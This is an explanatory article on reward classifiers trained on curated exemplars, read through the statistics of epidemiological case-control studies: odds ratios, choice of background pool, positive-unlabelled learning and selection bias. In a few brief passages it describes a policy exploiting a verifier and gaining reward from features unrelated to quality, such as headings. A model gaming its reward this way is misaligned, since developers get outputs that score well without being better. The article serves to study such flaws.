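# Reward classifiers trained on hand-picked examples, read as case-control studies

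## Exemplar-trained rewards and the case-control design

In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores something an AI system has done. To train a language model by reinforcement learning, a developer has the model answer many prompts and gives each answer a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Robot training works the same way, except that the reward scores an attempt at a physical task, such as opening a drawer or stacking a block. The system being trained is called a policy. For each prompt or situation, a policy gives a probability distribution over possible outputs.

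The reward sometimes comes from a program that checks the output, for example by running tests on code. Sometimes it comes from a second model, which developers train on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Often, though, developers have neither a checker nor comparisons, only a collection of outputs they believe to be good, such as answers by specialists or recordings of a skilled operator guiding a robot arm.

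A classifier can turn that collection into a reward. The developer takes the n1 good outputs (the exemplars), draws n0 other outputs from a background pool, which often contains the policy's own answers, and trains a classifier to predict which set an output came from. For a new output x, the classifier returns a probability D(x) that is high when x resembles the exemplars and low when it resembles the background. The reward is D(x) or some function of it.

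Epidemiologists use the same design in case-control studies, where they gather people who have a disease and people who do not, then look for differences between the groups. Such a sample can show how strongly a feature is associated with the disease, but not how common the disease is. A classifier trained on exemplars has the same limit, so a D(x) of 0.9 does not by itself mean that the output has a 90% chance of being good.

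### Where these rewards are in use

The best-known version is adversarial imitation learning. In GAIL, a 2016 method by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, a classifier learns to separate an expert's behaviour from the policy's, the policy trains to look more like the expert, and the two steps alternate. In robotics, developers train success classifiers to distinguish camera images of a finished task from images of the robot's other attempts, then reward the robot when the classifier scores a new image as a success. Web-text quality filters use the same kind of score to select data. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell curated text from raw web pages and used it to choose training documents, without training a policy on the score.

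The idea has returned for language models in the last two years. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe two methods related to their own. RARO (2025) trains a policy and a critic together on pairs of expert and policy answers, without a program to check the task. VARL (2026) combines a classifier that distinguishes demonstrations from policy outputs with a reward that a program can verify, partly to stop the policy from exploiting the verifier.

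Their own method, PARED, is the simplest of the three to follow, because its classifier works on eight measured features of an answer. These include its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, both from another language model. The classifier combines the features, their squares and their pairwise products into one score for how much an answer looks like an expert demonstration, and the reward is the logarithm of D(x). A developer can use the reward to pick the best of several answers or to train the policy.

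In the main experiment, the exemplars were 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adult and child readers, and the policy was a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. Wiliński and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to copy the exemplars. A judge model then preferred its answers to the original model's in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training on the PARED reward raised this to 85.8%. Training the fine-tuned model to maximise the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered it to 73.8%, so the classifier had learned something about the exemplars that the two scores alone did not provide. Without fine-tuning first, PARED reached only 72.1%. On this evidence, the reward works better when it is added to fine-tuning on the exemplars than when it replaces it.

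### Sampling by outcome

In a cohort study, researchers enrol a large group of healthy people, record their habits, and wait to see who falls ill. In a case-control study, they start with people who are already ill and compare their past habits with those of people who are not. *Real-world evidence for primary care* (Von Pressentin, Motlhatlhedi et al., 2025) gives the example of type 2 diabetes. Researchers recruit adults with a diagnosis as cases and adults of similar age and sex without one as controls, then ask both groups about past diet, exercise, smoking and drinking. Each of these habits is an exposure, meaning any feature whose link with the disease is under study. Ideally, cases and controls come from the same source population, so that the controls show how common each exposure would have been among the cases if they had stayed well.

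Working backwards from outcomes saves time and effort. As Cornfield pointed out in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, the risk of any one disease in any one year is small, so a study that follows people forward must watch very large numbers of them, usually for several years, and most never get the disease. Good outputs can be just as scarce. If 2% of a model's answers are good, a random thousand will contain about twenty, and someone has to grade all thousand to find them.

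The case-control design proved its value in research on smoking and lung cancer. For *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) asked twenty London hospitals to notify them of every patient admitted with cancer of the lung, stomach, colon or rectum, and compared the smoking habits of the lung cancer patients with those of other patients. According to *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005), this was one of five case-control studies within nine months to link cigarettes with lung cancer in men. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated over one of the papers because the method was unfamiliar. Many doctors treated the results as provocative rather than conclusive until large cohort studies confirmed them.

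In a case-control study, the investigators decide how many cases and controls to recruit, so the proportion of sick people in their data reflects their budget rather than the disease rate. Farewell and Farewell (2016) explain in *Study design* that when both numbers are fixed in advance, the study can compare disease rates between groups but cannot estimate the rates themselves. The same limit applies when a developer chooses n1 and n0. With 500 exemplars and 500 background outputs, half the data set is exemplars whether good outputs are common or very rare.

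### Odds, the odds ratio and a worked table

This kind of sampling preserves the odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p). A probability of 75% is odds of 3, and a probability of 2% is odds of about 0.02. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

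Suppose a model has produced 100,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are good, and that 1,200 of the good outputs and 19,600 of the other 98,000 cite a source. If we draw 500 good outputs and 500 others at random, on average 300 of the good ones and 100 of the others will cite a source.

| | Good | Other | Share good | Odds of being good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000: cites a source | 1,200 | 19,600 | 5.8% | 0.0612 |
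| All 100,000: cites none | 800 | 78,400 | 1.0% | 0.0102 |
| Sample of 1,000: cites a source | 300 | 100 | 75% | 3 |
| Sample of 1,000: cites none | 200 | 400 | 33% | 0.5 |

The odds ratio is 6 in both the population (0.0612/0.0102) and the sample (3/0.5). But three quarters of the source-citing outputs in the sample are good, compared with fewer than 6% in the population. Anyone who trained a classifier on the sample and read its output as the probability that a source-citing output is good would overestimate that probability by a factor of thirteen.

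The draw took one in 4 good outputs and one in 196 of the others, so good outputs were 49 times as likely to enter the sample. This multiplied the odds in both rows by 49 (0.0612 × 49 ≈ 3, and 0.0102 × 49 ≈ 0.5). The 49 cancels when one row's odds are divided by the other's, so the ratio stays the same.

Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, gave the general argument in 1951. A case-control study measures how common the exposure is among the sick and the well, but doctors want to know how common the disease is among the exposed and the unexposed. Cornfield showed that the odds ratio is the same in either direction. In the worked table, 60% of good outputs cite a source (odds of 1.5) and 20% of the others do (odds of 0.25), so the odds ratio is again 1.5/0.25 = 6. He added that when the disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which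 is the ratio of the two disease rates and is easier to understand. Breslow and Day (1980), in *Measures of Disease*, call this approximation the critical link between studies that look back and studies that look forward.

Rarity matters only for that last step. Among the 100,000 outputs, the ratio of the shares is 5.7, close to the odds ratio of 6. In the sample, where half the outputs are good, it is 2.25. Von Pressentin and colleagues warn that odds ratios may substantially overstate relative risks once more than about 10% of people have the outcome. For a model that gives good answers half the time, an odds ratio of 6 does not mean "six times as likely to be good".

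The other, stricter condition is that the chance of entering the sample must not depend on the exposure among cases or among controls, though it may differ between the two groups. Breslow and Day work through a population of 10,000 in which the true odds ratio is 2.03. A study of all 382 cases and a tenth of the healthy people recovers that ratio, apart from rounding. If the investigators instead take 10% of the exposed controls and only 5% of the unexposed ones, the odds ratio falls to 1.02 and the effect seems to disappear. Uneven sampling can also inflate the odds ratio. If the person who picks exemplars is twice as likely to pick a good output when it cites a source, the odds ratio of 6 in the worked table becomes 12, and no one could detect the distortion from the sample alone.

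Cornfield's method could estimate relative risk from small samples. The first of fourteen smoking studies that he later tabulated had 86 lung cancer patients, 3 of them nonsmokers, and 86 controls, 14 of them nonsmokers. Those four numbers give a relative risk of 5.4. All fourteen studies found a higher risk for smokers, though the estimates ranged from 1.2 to 36.4. Thun estimates that Doll and Hill would have reported a relative risk of 14 in 1950 if the method had been available.

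### From one feature to many

A table works for one or two yes-or-no features, but outputs differ in hundreds of ways at once, many of them matters of degree. Epidemiologists and machine-learning engineers both use logistic regression to handle this many features. It models the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], as a constant, called the intercept, plus a weighted sum of the features. A logit of 0 is a probability of one half, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The weight on a feature is the logarithm of an odds ratio, the change in log-odds when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

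With citing a source as the only feature (1 if the output cites one, 0 if not), the two halves of the worked table give

- in the population, logit = −4.58 + 1.79 × cites
- in the sample, logit = −0.69 + 1.79 × cites

The weight is ln 6 = 1.79 in both. Only the intercept differs, and a developer who knows the true share of good outputs can correct it.

Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, proved that an analyst can run ordinary logistic regression on case-control data as if the investigators had followed people forward, and that both the odds ratios and their standard errors will be right in large samples. This needed proof because ordinary logistic regression takes the features as given and the outcome as random, whereas in a case-control study the investigators fix the outcome and find out the features afterwards. The proper likelihood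 for such data is the probability of the features given the outcome, but their result means the analyst doesn't have to model how every feature varies in the population.

J. A. Anderson had reached the result for the odds ratios in 1972, but only for features with discrete values, such as yes or no. Prentice and Pyke removed that restriction, as Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000) recount in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*. The more general result matters for rewards because features such as length or a helpfulness score vary continuously. Breslow and colleagues also confirm that case-control data do not determine the population's intercept, however large the sample.

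Many reward classifiers are neural networks, which have no short list of weights to inspect, but part of the theory still applies to them. In *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, Breslow and Day use Bayes' rule to show that sampling by outcome multiplies everyone's odds by the same constant. This result doesn't require the logit to be a weighted sum, so it also holds for a network, provided that the network fits the sample well and selection depended only on the outcome. Prentice and Pyke derived their standard errors for a logistic model with a fixed set of features, so their derivation doesn't cover a large network.

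### Matching the two vocabularies

Machine learning already uses the medical term "case-control" in learning from positive and unlabelled data, where the learner has some examples known to be positive and many others of unknown status. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call this the case-control scenario when the two sets are drawn separately. Their unlabelled set comes from the whole population, including positives, whereas textbook controls do not have the disease, and this difference changes what the classifier estimates.

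The analogy is imperfect in two other ways. A diagnosis of lung cancer rests on medical evidence about the patient, whereas exemplars are picked by a person or process, and another might have picked differently. Doll and Hill's study also didn't change how Londoners smoked, but a policy changes in response to its reward, so after a few rounds of training the background pool may no longer represent the current population of outputs.

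| Case-control study | Reward learning | In the worked table |
|---|---|---|
| Case: a person with the disease | Exemplar: an output that a person or process picked as good | The 500 good outputs |
| Control: a person without the disease | An output drawn from the background pool | The 500 other outputs |
| Exposure: a habit or trait that may go with the disease | Any feature of an output, such as its length or tone | Citing a source |
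| Source population: the people from whom cases and controls come | The outputs to which the score will apply, usually the policy's answers to a set of prompts | All 100,000 outputs |
| Prevalence: the share of that population with the disease | Base rate, t: the share of those outputs that are good | 2% |

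## What the classifier estimates with a clean or a mixed pool

A clean background pool contains only outputs that are not good, like the controls in a textbook case-control study. A developer who samples the policy's answers without grading them gets a mixed pool, which is a random draw from all outputs, including good ones. The classifier's score follows the odds that an output is good if the pool is clean, and the probability that it is good if the pool is mixed. Odds and probability are nearly equal when good outputs are rare, but differ widely when good outputs are common.

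### The best possible classifier

Suppose that the exemplars are a random sample of all good outputs, which is often untrue but keeps the derivation simple. Write p(x|good) for how common output x is among good outputs, and b(x) for how common it is in the background pool. On average, the training set then contains n1 · p(x|good) copies of x with the label "exemplar" and n0 · b(x) copies with the label "background". The share of copies with the exemplar label is

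D(x) = n1 · p(x|good) / [n1 · p(x|good) + n0 · b(x)]

This is Bayes' rule applied to the training set. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Average log loss is lowest when the classifier returns this share, so a flexible classifier with plenty of data comes close to it.

The logit of D(x) is therefore

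s(x) = ln[p(x|good) / b(x)] + ln(n1/n0)

The fraction in the first term is the density ratio, which is how many times more common x is among the exemplars than in the pool. The second term depends only on how many outputs the developer collected and is zero when the two sets are the same size.

- With a clean pool, b(x) is p(x|not good), so s(x) = ln[p(x|good) / p(x|not good)] + ln(n1/n0). By Bayes' rule, this density ratio equals the odds that x is good, divided by the odds that a randomly chosen output is good, t/(1 − t).
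- With a mixed pool, b(x) is p(x), the frequency of x among all outputs, so s(x) = ln[p(x|good) / p(x)] + ln(n1/n0). By Bayes' rule, this density ratio equals P(good|x)/t, the probability that x is good divided by the base rate.

t, n1 and n0 are the same for every output, so with a clean pool exp(s) is proportional to the odds that an output is good, and with a mixed pool it is proportional to the probability that the output is good.

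Outputs rank in the same order with either pool, because the odds rise whenever the probability does, but the gaps between them differ. If one output has a 90% chance of being good and another has a 99% chance, their odds are 9 and 99. With a clean pool, exp(s) is then 11 times as high for the second output, but with a mixed pool it is only 1.1 times as high. For outputs with chances of 0.1% and 1%, the factor is about 10 with either pool. A mixed pool therefore shrinks differences among the best outputs and leaves differences among poor ones almost unchanged.

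A mixed pool also puts a ceiling on the score. The probability that an output is good cannot exceed 1, so exp(s) cannot exceed n1/(n0 · t). If the two sets are the same size and 40% of outputs are good, exp(s) is at most 2.5 and D(x) is at most 0.71, even for an output that is certain to be good. This is because the pool contains equally good outputs labeled as background, so a classifier that stops at 0.7 is not a sign that training went wrong. With a clean pool, D(x) can approach 1 if the evidence is strong enough.

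### The worked table with a mixed pool

In the worked example, 20,800 of the 100,000 outputs cite a source, so a random draw of 500 from all outputs will contain, on average, 104 that cite a source and 396 that don't. About ten of the 500 will be good.

| | 500 exemplars | Clean pool of 500 | Mixed pool of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 300 | 100 | 104 |
| Cites none | 200 | 400 | 396 |
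| Odds of citing a source | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.263 |
| Exemplars' odds divided by the pool's odds | | 6 | 5.71 |

The clean pool gives an odds ratio of 6, and the mixed pool gives a relative risk of 5.71. At a base rate of 2%, the difference is too small to matter.

Now suppose that 40% of outputs are good, while 60% of good outputs and 20% of the others still cite a source. The clean pool looks exactly as before. A mixed pool of 500 now has 180 outputs that cite a source and 320 that do not, and the ratio falls to 1.5/0.5625, or 2.67. The same calculation at other base rates gives:

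| Base rate | Good, among outputs that cite a source | Good, among outputs that cite none | Ratio from a clean pool | Ratio from a mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 6 | 5.71 |
| 10% | 25.0% | 5.3% | 6 | 4.75 |
| 40% | 66.7% | 25.0% | 6 | 2.67 |
| 80% | 92.3% | 66.7% | 6 | 1.38 |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The clean-pool ratio measures how good outputs differ from the others, and it stays the same as long as that difference does. The mixed-pool ratio measures how much more likely an output is to be good if it cites a source, and this increase cannot be large when most outputs are already good. Two developers with the same exemplars will therefore get different weights for the same feature if one samples the mixed pool from a weak policy and the other from a strong one.

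### Three ways to draw controls

Epidemiologists also meet this difference, because they draw controls in three ways. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, compares the three on an invented cohort of 40,000 people, half of them exposed, followed for ten years. 6,000 of the exposed and 3,000 of the unexposed fall ill, so the odds of exposure among the cases are 2. Each study's result then depends on the odds of exposure among the people eligible as controls.

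| Where the controls come from | Exposed and unexposed among those eligible | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still well at the end (cumulative incidence sampling) | 14,000 and 17,000 people | 2.43 | Odds ratio |
| Everyone in the cohort at the start (case-cohort sampling) | 20,000 and 20,000 people | 2.00 | Risk ratio |
| People still at risk at each moment (density sampling) | 170,000 and 185,000 person-years | 2.18 | Rate ratio |

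A rate counts cases per person-year, and each person contributes only the years before falling ill. Someone who becomes ill halfway through the study contributes five years instead of ten, so the rate ratio lies between the other two here. If the disease is rare, all three ratios are nearly equal. Pearce adds that most modern studies use density sampling and few draw controls only from people who stayed well.

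A clean pool corresponds to cumulative incidence sampling, and a mixed pool to case-cohort sampling. Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*, use the algebra of a two-by-two table to show why drawing the comparison group from everyone gives a risk ratio. In the example with a 2% base rate, the mixed pool compares the odds of citing a source among good outputs, 1,200/800, with the odds among all outputs, 20,800/79,200. The ratio of these odds equals 1,200/20,800 divided by 800/79,200, which is the share of good outputs among those that cite a source divided by the share among those that do not. This holds whether or not good outputs are rare.

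Under case-cohort sampling, the same person can be both a case and a control. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2022) state in *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* that investigators must not exclude anyone who was at risk at the start from selection as a control. Likewise, if an exemplar for a reward classifier also turns up in the mixed pool, the developer should leave it there. Removing such duplicates takes out only good outputs, so the pool no longer represents all outputs.

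Density sampling has no counterpart in a single fixed pool, since an output does not spend time at risk. The nearest parallel is a pool that the developer redraws as the policy changes. Kerr and colleagues warn that even in medicine this kind of sampling does not guarantee a rate ratio. If the analysis ignores when each case and control entered the study, it estimates the rate ratio only when both the effect of the exposure and the share of people exposed stay constant over time. In one of their examples, the effect quadruples over three weeks while many people become newly exposed. The true rate ratio is 3.34, but the study's estimate would be 2.61.

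### Contaminated controls

Controls can also include cases by accident. Liu, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Positive and Unlabeled Data*, cite a prostate cancer study in which 20% to 40% of the control group had undetected cancer. A general form of the density ratio shows how much this matters. If r is the ratio that a clean pool would give and u is the share of good outputs in the actual pool, the classifier estimates

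r / (1 − u + u · r)

This is the clean-pool ratio when u = 0 and the mixed-pool ratio when u = t. A feature found in 60% of cases and 20% of healthy people has an odds ratio of 6, which would shrink to 3.9 if a fifth of the controls were undetected cases and to 2.7 if two fifths were. The calculation assumes that undetected cases resemble diagnosed ones. Liu and colleagues doubt this, since doctors may have missed the undetected cases because their symptoms were milder.

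A control group that contains cases does no harm if the analyst allows for it. Lancaster and Imbens (1996), in *Case-control studies with contaminated controls*, treated the use of such a group as a study design in its own right. They had in mind a researcher who has a sample of, say, unemployed people and compares them with a random sample of the population from another source, which did not record who was unemployed. In an earlier version of the work, Imbens and Lancaster (1993) show that these two samples determine P(x)/q, where P(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x is unemployed and q is the overall unemployment rate. This is the mixed-pool result above, with q in place of t. From it, the researcher can calculate how many times as likely one person is to be unemployed as another, whereas a standard case-control study gives the ratio of their odds. If the researcher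 also knows q, the data determine P(x) itself.

They also found that Prentice and Pyke's licence to run ordinary logistic regression on case-control data does not carry over. With contaminated controls the sample does not follow a logistic model, even if the population does. Write η(x) for the true log-odds that x is good. The mixed-pool score is then

s(x) = −ln(1 + exp(−η(x))) + ln(n1/n0) − ln t

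The slope of s(x) against the true log-odds η(x) is 1 − P(good|x). The score therefore rises almost one for one with η(x) when x is unlikely to be good, but only half as fast when x has an even chance of being good. Ordinary logistic regression fits a straight line to this curve, which makes the weights too small. If citing a source is the only feature and the base rate is 40%, the weight is ln 2.67 = 0.98 instead of 1.79. A neural network can fit the curve, but its output is still on the scale of the probability, not the odds.

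If the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, the base rate can in principle be read from the height at which the curve levels off, so the analyst can estimate everything from the two samples alone. Imbens and Lancaster tested this on simulated data sets of 400 observations, half of them cases, with 200 data sets for each of three settings. Without the base rate, their estimator failed to reach an answer in 11, 2 and 19 of the 200 runs. With the base rate, it always reached one and was more precise. In the first setting, where half the population were cases, knowing the base rate reduced the standard deviation of the estimated intercept from 0.98 to 0.10, and that of the first feature's weight from 0.48 to 0.29. The curve therefore carries some information about the base rate, but too little to replace measuring it directly.

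### The two scenarios of positive-unlabelled learning

Machine-learning researchers also study this problem, as learning from positive and unlabelled data. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the contaminated case-control study as an example. The field distinguishes two ways such data arise, which lead to different pools.

In the case-control scenario already described, positives and unlabelled examples are drawn separately, and the unlabelled examples come from the whole population. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) describes a company that takes its positives from people who already use an app and its unlabelled examples from a broader pool of random individuals. A developer who gathers exemplars from an archive and separately samples the policy's answers is also in the case-control scenario, and has a mixed pool.

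In the single-training-set scenario, the learner draws one set of examples and then labels some of the positives in it. This happens when reviewers pick out some of the good answers in a batch from the policy as exemplars and use the rest of the batch as the background pool. That pool falls between clean and mixed. If a share t of the batch is good and reviewers pick out a fraction c of the good answers, the share of good answers in the pool is t(1 − c)/(1 − ct). In a batch of 1,000 with 400 good answers, reviewers who pick out 360 of them leave a pool of 640, of which 40 (about 6%) are good. If they pick out only 40, the pool is 37.5% good, close to the 40% in the whole batch.

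In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) gave the best-known result for the single-training-set scenario. An output has the exemplar label only if it is good and a reviewer picked it. If every good output has the same chance c of being picked, then the classifier's score is D(x) = c · P(good|x), and dividing it by c gives the probability that x is good. Elkan and Noto tested this on 500 positive and 1,000 negative artificial data points, with a fifth of the positives labeled, and estimated c as 0.193 when the true value was 0.2.

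Dividing D by c gives wrong answers in the case-control scenario, because P(good|x) is proportional there to the odds D/(1 − D), not to D. Suppose a developer merges 500 exemplars with a mixed pool of 500 outputs, of which 40%, or 200, are good. The merged data then contain 700 good outputs, and 500 of them have the exemplar label, so c is 0.714. Among outputs that cite a source, 300 of 480 are exemplars, so D is 0.625, and dividing by c gives an estimate of 87.5% good. The true figure for the policy's outputs is 66.7%. For outputs that cite no source, the estimate is 53.8% and the true figure is 25%. Both estimates are correct for the merged data, where the added exemplars raise the share of good outputs to 70%, but they are wrong for the policy's own outputs.

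Elkan and Noto also point out that a learner can estimate the base rate in the single-training-set scenario but not from two separate samples. Imbens and Lancaster's estimator can do so from two samples only because it assumes a particular form for the log-odds.

The opposite error, treating a nearly clean pool as mixed, also occurs. Many methods for the case-control scenario have to estimate a classifier's loss on negatives without any labelled negatives. They calculate the loss as if every output in the pool were negative, then subtract the part that comes from the positives, which they estimate from the exemplars and the base rate. This works if the pool contains positives at the base rate. In the batch where reviewers found 360 of the 400 good outputs, the method would subtract as if 40% of the pool were good, when only 6% is. The estimated loss on negatives would then be too low and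 could even fall below zero, which is impossible for a real loss.

Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, tested the effect of using a method designed for the wrong sampling scenario on 18 data sets of images, text and tables. They compared nnPU, a popular case-control method, with a version adapted to the single-training-set scenario. When only 10% of positives had labels, the two methods performed similarly, and the wrong one sometimes did slightly better. At 90%, the method designed for the scenario did better on 16 of the 18 data sets in the single-training-set scenario and on 17 in the case-control scenario. Some gaps were very large. On single-training-set data from MNIST (handwritten digits), the adapted version had 99.2% accuracy and the original had 67.8%. On case-control data from EuroSAT (satellite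 images), the original had 95.6% and the adapted version had 24.6%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that researchers often test case-control methods on single-training-set data, which makes the methods look worse than they are. In these tests, accuracy fell as the number of labelled positives grew, because each new label took another positive out of the pool. They correct for this by putting the labelled positives back into the pool when calculating the loss on it, so that the pool again represents all outputs. On one image-classification task, this raised the accuracy of all six methods they tried by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points, although on a harder task one of the six did slightly worse. A developer whose reviewers pick exemplars out of a batch of policy answers can likewise use the whole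 batch, exemplars included, as a mixed pool.

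## Choosing the exemplars

The formula for the classifier's score assumes that the exemplars are a random sample of all good outputs. Curators rarely sample at random. They pick outputs that are easy to find and that stand out to them, so a classifier trained on their choices learns these selection habits along with quality.

### The selection term

Write e(x) for the chance that curators pick output x as an exemplar, given that x is good, and c for the average of e(x) over all good outputs. Bekker and Davis call e(x) the propensity score. Curators' favourites turn up among the exemplars e(x)/c times as often as they do among good outputs in general:

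p(x|exemplar) = [e(x)/c] · p(x|good)

Putting this in place of p(x|good) in the formula for the logit gives

s(x) = ln[p(x|good) / b(x)] + ln[e(x)/c] + ln(n1/n0)

The last term is the same for every output, so a developer can subtract it. The middle term, the selection term, varies with the output x, so it adds ln[e(x1)/e(x2)] to the difference between the scores of two outputs, x1 and x2. Adding a constant to both scores leaves that difference unchanged, so only a correction that depends on x can remove the selection term.

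The term is zero when e(x) = c for every good output, an assumption that researchers call "selected completely at random". The size of c doesn't matter, so curators who pick one good output in a thousand can satisfy the assumption just as well as curators who pick half. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still describes the assumption as standard, although *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) pointed out that real data often violate it.

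They proposed a weaker assumption, "selected at random", which lets e(x) vary, but only with features the learner can observe. Despite its name, this kind of selection can be heavily biased. Even this assumption fails if curators favour answers by colleagues they trust and the data do not record who wrote each answer. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, consider modelling impossible in that situation until the missing variable becomes available.

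Epidemiologists correct a single odds ratio for the same distortion. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* gives the classical method, which starts from the chance S of entering the study for each combination of disease and exposure:

selection-bias odds ratio = (S for exposed cases × S for unexposed controls) / (S for unexposed cases × S for exposed controls)

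Dividing the observed odds ratio by this factor gives the corrected one. If the developer draws the background pool without regard to the feature, the two control terms cancel, and the factor reduces to e(x) with the feature divided by e(x) without it. Uneven picking adds the logarithm of that ratio to the feature's weight.

### A preference for headings

Suppose half of all outputs use headings and headings have nothing to do with quality. Curators like the tidy look, so they pick good outputs with headings three times as often as good outputs without them.

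| | Good outputs | e(x) | Exemplars | ln[e(x)/c] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With headings | 500 | 15% | 75 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |
| Without headings | 500 | 5% | 25 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |

Here c is 10%, and 75% of the exemplars have headings, compared with half of the background pool, whether clean or mixed. The odds of having headings are 3 among the exemplars and 1 in the pool, so headings get a weight of ln 3 = 1.10. Citing a source, which does correlate with quality in the worked table, gets a weight of 1.79 with a clean pool. A policy can therefore gain about three fifths as much reward by adding headings as by citing a source, and training on the reward can make headings far more common than they were among the exemplars.

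Correcting the intercept exactly doesn't help. At a base rate of 40%, outputs that cite a source have a 66.7% chance of being good, or odds of 2. If headings are also unrelated to sources, the corrected classifier multiplies these odds by 1.5 for outputs with headings and by 0.5 for those without, giving 75% and 50%. Lowering the intercept to bring down the 75% would push the 50% further below the true 66.7%.

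Adding more exemplars does not remove the bias either. With 500 exemplars and 500 background outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2.3 to 3.9. With 5,000 of each, it runs from about 2.8 to 3.3. The interval narrows around 3, but the true odds ratio is 1.

### Published, surviving and striking examples

In 1946 Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, warned against studying the links between diseases in hospital patients alone. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* also calls the resulting error, Berkson's bias, "admission-rate bias", because it arises when cases and controls enter hospital at different rates. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* illustrates it with two groups of students looking for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which it assumes are unrelated. The students who use 10,000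 randomly selected charts find a risk ratio of 1.0. Those who use only patients from the rheumatology clinic find a ratio below 1 and conclude that gout might protect against rheumatoid arthritis. People go to the clinic because something is wrong with their joints, so patients without gout are more likely than those with gout to have rheumatoid arthritis.

Choosing exemplars from published work can have the same effect. Suppose editors receive 400 answers, 100 for each combination of good or not good and funny or not funny, so that humour is unrelated to quality. They publish 80 of the good funny answers, 50 of the good plain ones, 50 of the funny ones that are not good, and 10 that are neither. Among the published answers, the odds of being funny are 1.6 (80/50) for good answers and 5 (50/10) for the others, which gives an odds ratio of 0.32. A developer who took both exemplars and background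 outputs from this archive would therefore train a reward that penalises humour. If the background outputs were instead unpublished policy answers, half of them funny, the same exemplars would give an odds ratio of 1.6, and the reward would favour humour.

Prevalence-incidence bias, also called Neyman bias, arises when researchers recruit people already living with a disease instead of newly diagnosed patients, and so miss those who died quickly. If an exposure makes the disease deadlier, it will be rarer among the survivors, and its effect will look weaker than it is. *Survival bias and drug interaction can attenuate cross-sectional case-control comparisons of genes* used computer simulations to show that this bias can substantially reduce the apparent risk from a genetic variant. Sampling survivors can also produce false effects. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* describes research on tooth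 decay and thiazide, a blood pressure drug. An analysis that included people already taking the drug suggested that it did harm, while one limited to people just starting it found no significant difference.

Exemplars from an old archive have passed every filter that has run on it. In the worked table, 300 of 500 good outputs cite a source. If the archive deletes answers with dead links, and this removes half of those 300, then 150 with a source and 200 without remain. The odds of citing a source fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and the odds ratio falls from 6 to 3. For medical studies, *Association Between Alzheimer Disease and Cancer With Evaluation of Study Biases* suggests leaving out people diagnosed before the study began, or reporting them separately. A developer can likewise pick from outputs as the model produces them, before any filter runs. This matters most when a filter removes every output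 of some kind, because e(x) is then zero for that kind and no later weighting can restore it.

Doctors also see a skewed selection of sick people, because those with obvious symptoms are more likely to seek help and get a diagnosis. Curators who look for striking successes skew their exemplars in the same way. If e(x) = k · P(good|x), meaning that curators pick an output more often the more clearly good it looks, then with a mixed pool exp(s) is proportional to the square of P(good|x). An output with a 90% chance of being good gets an exp(s) four times as high as one with a 45% chance, instead of twice as high. The ranking stays the same, but the reward exaggerates the gaps, and the classifier looks more accurate than it is when tested on such exemplars.

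### The selection diagram

Miguel Hernán and colleagues showed in 2004 that many selection biases with different names have the same causal structure, which can be drawn as a diagram. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The diagram for the headings example has three points, labeled "good", "headings" and "in the sample". No arrow joins "good" and "headings", because they are unrelated. An arrow runs from "good" to "in the sample" because the developer samples by outcome, and another runs from "headings" to "in the sample" because curators like headings. A box around "in the sample" shows that the classifier trains only on outputs in the sample.

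A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a collider. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that holding a collider fixed can create an association between its causes. Every case-control study has the arrow from "good", which does not distort the odds ratio by itself. The arrow from "headings" does distort it, because headings affect the selection of exemplars but not of the pool.

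Headings can also become linked to selection without influencing curators. Suppose all the exemplars come from one team, which happens to write with headings. The diagram then has a fourth point, "team", with arrows to "headings" and "in the sample", and no arrow from "headings" to "in the sample". The exemplars will still have too many headings. Sampling from all the teams would help, but hiding the formatting from curators would not.

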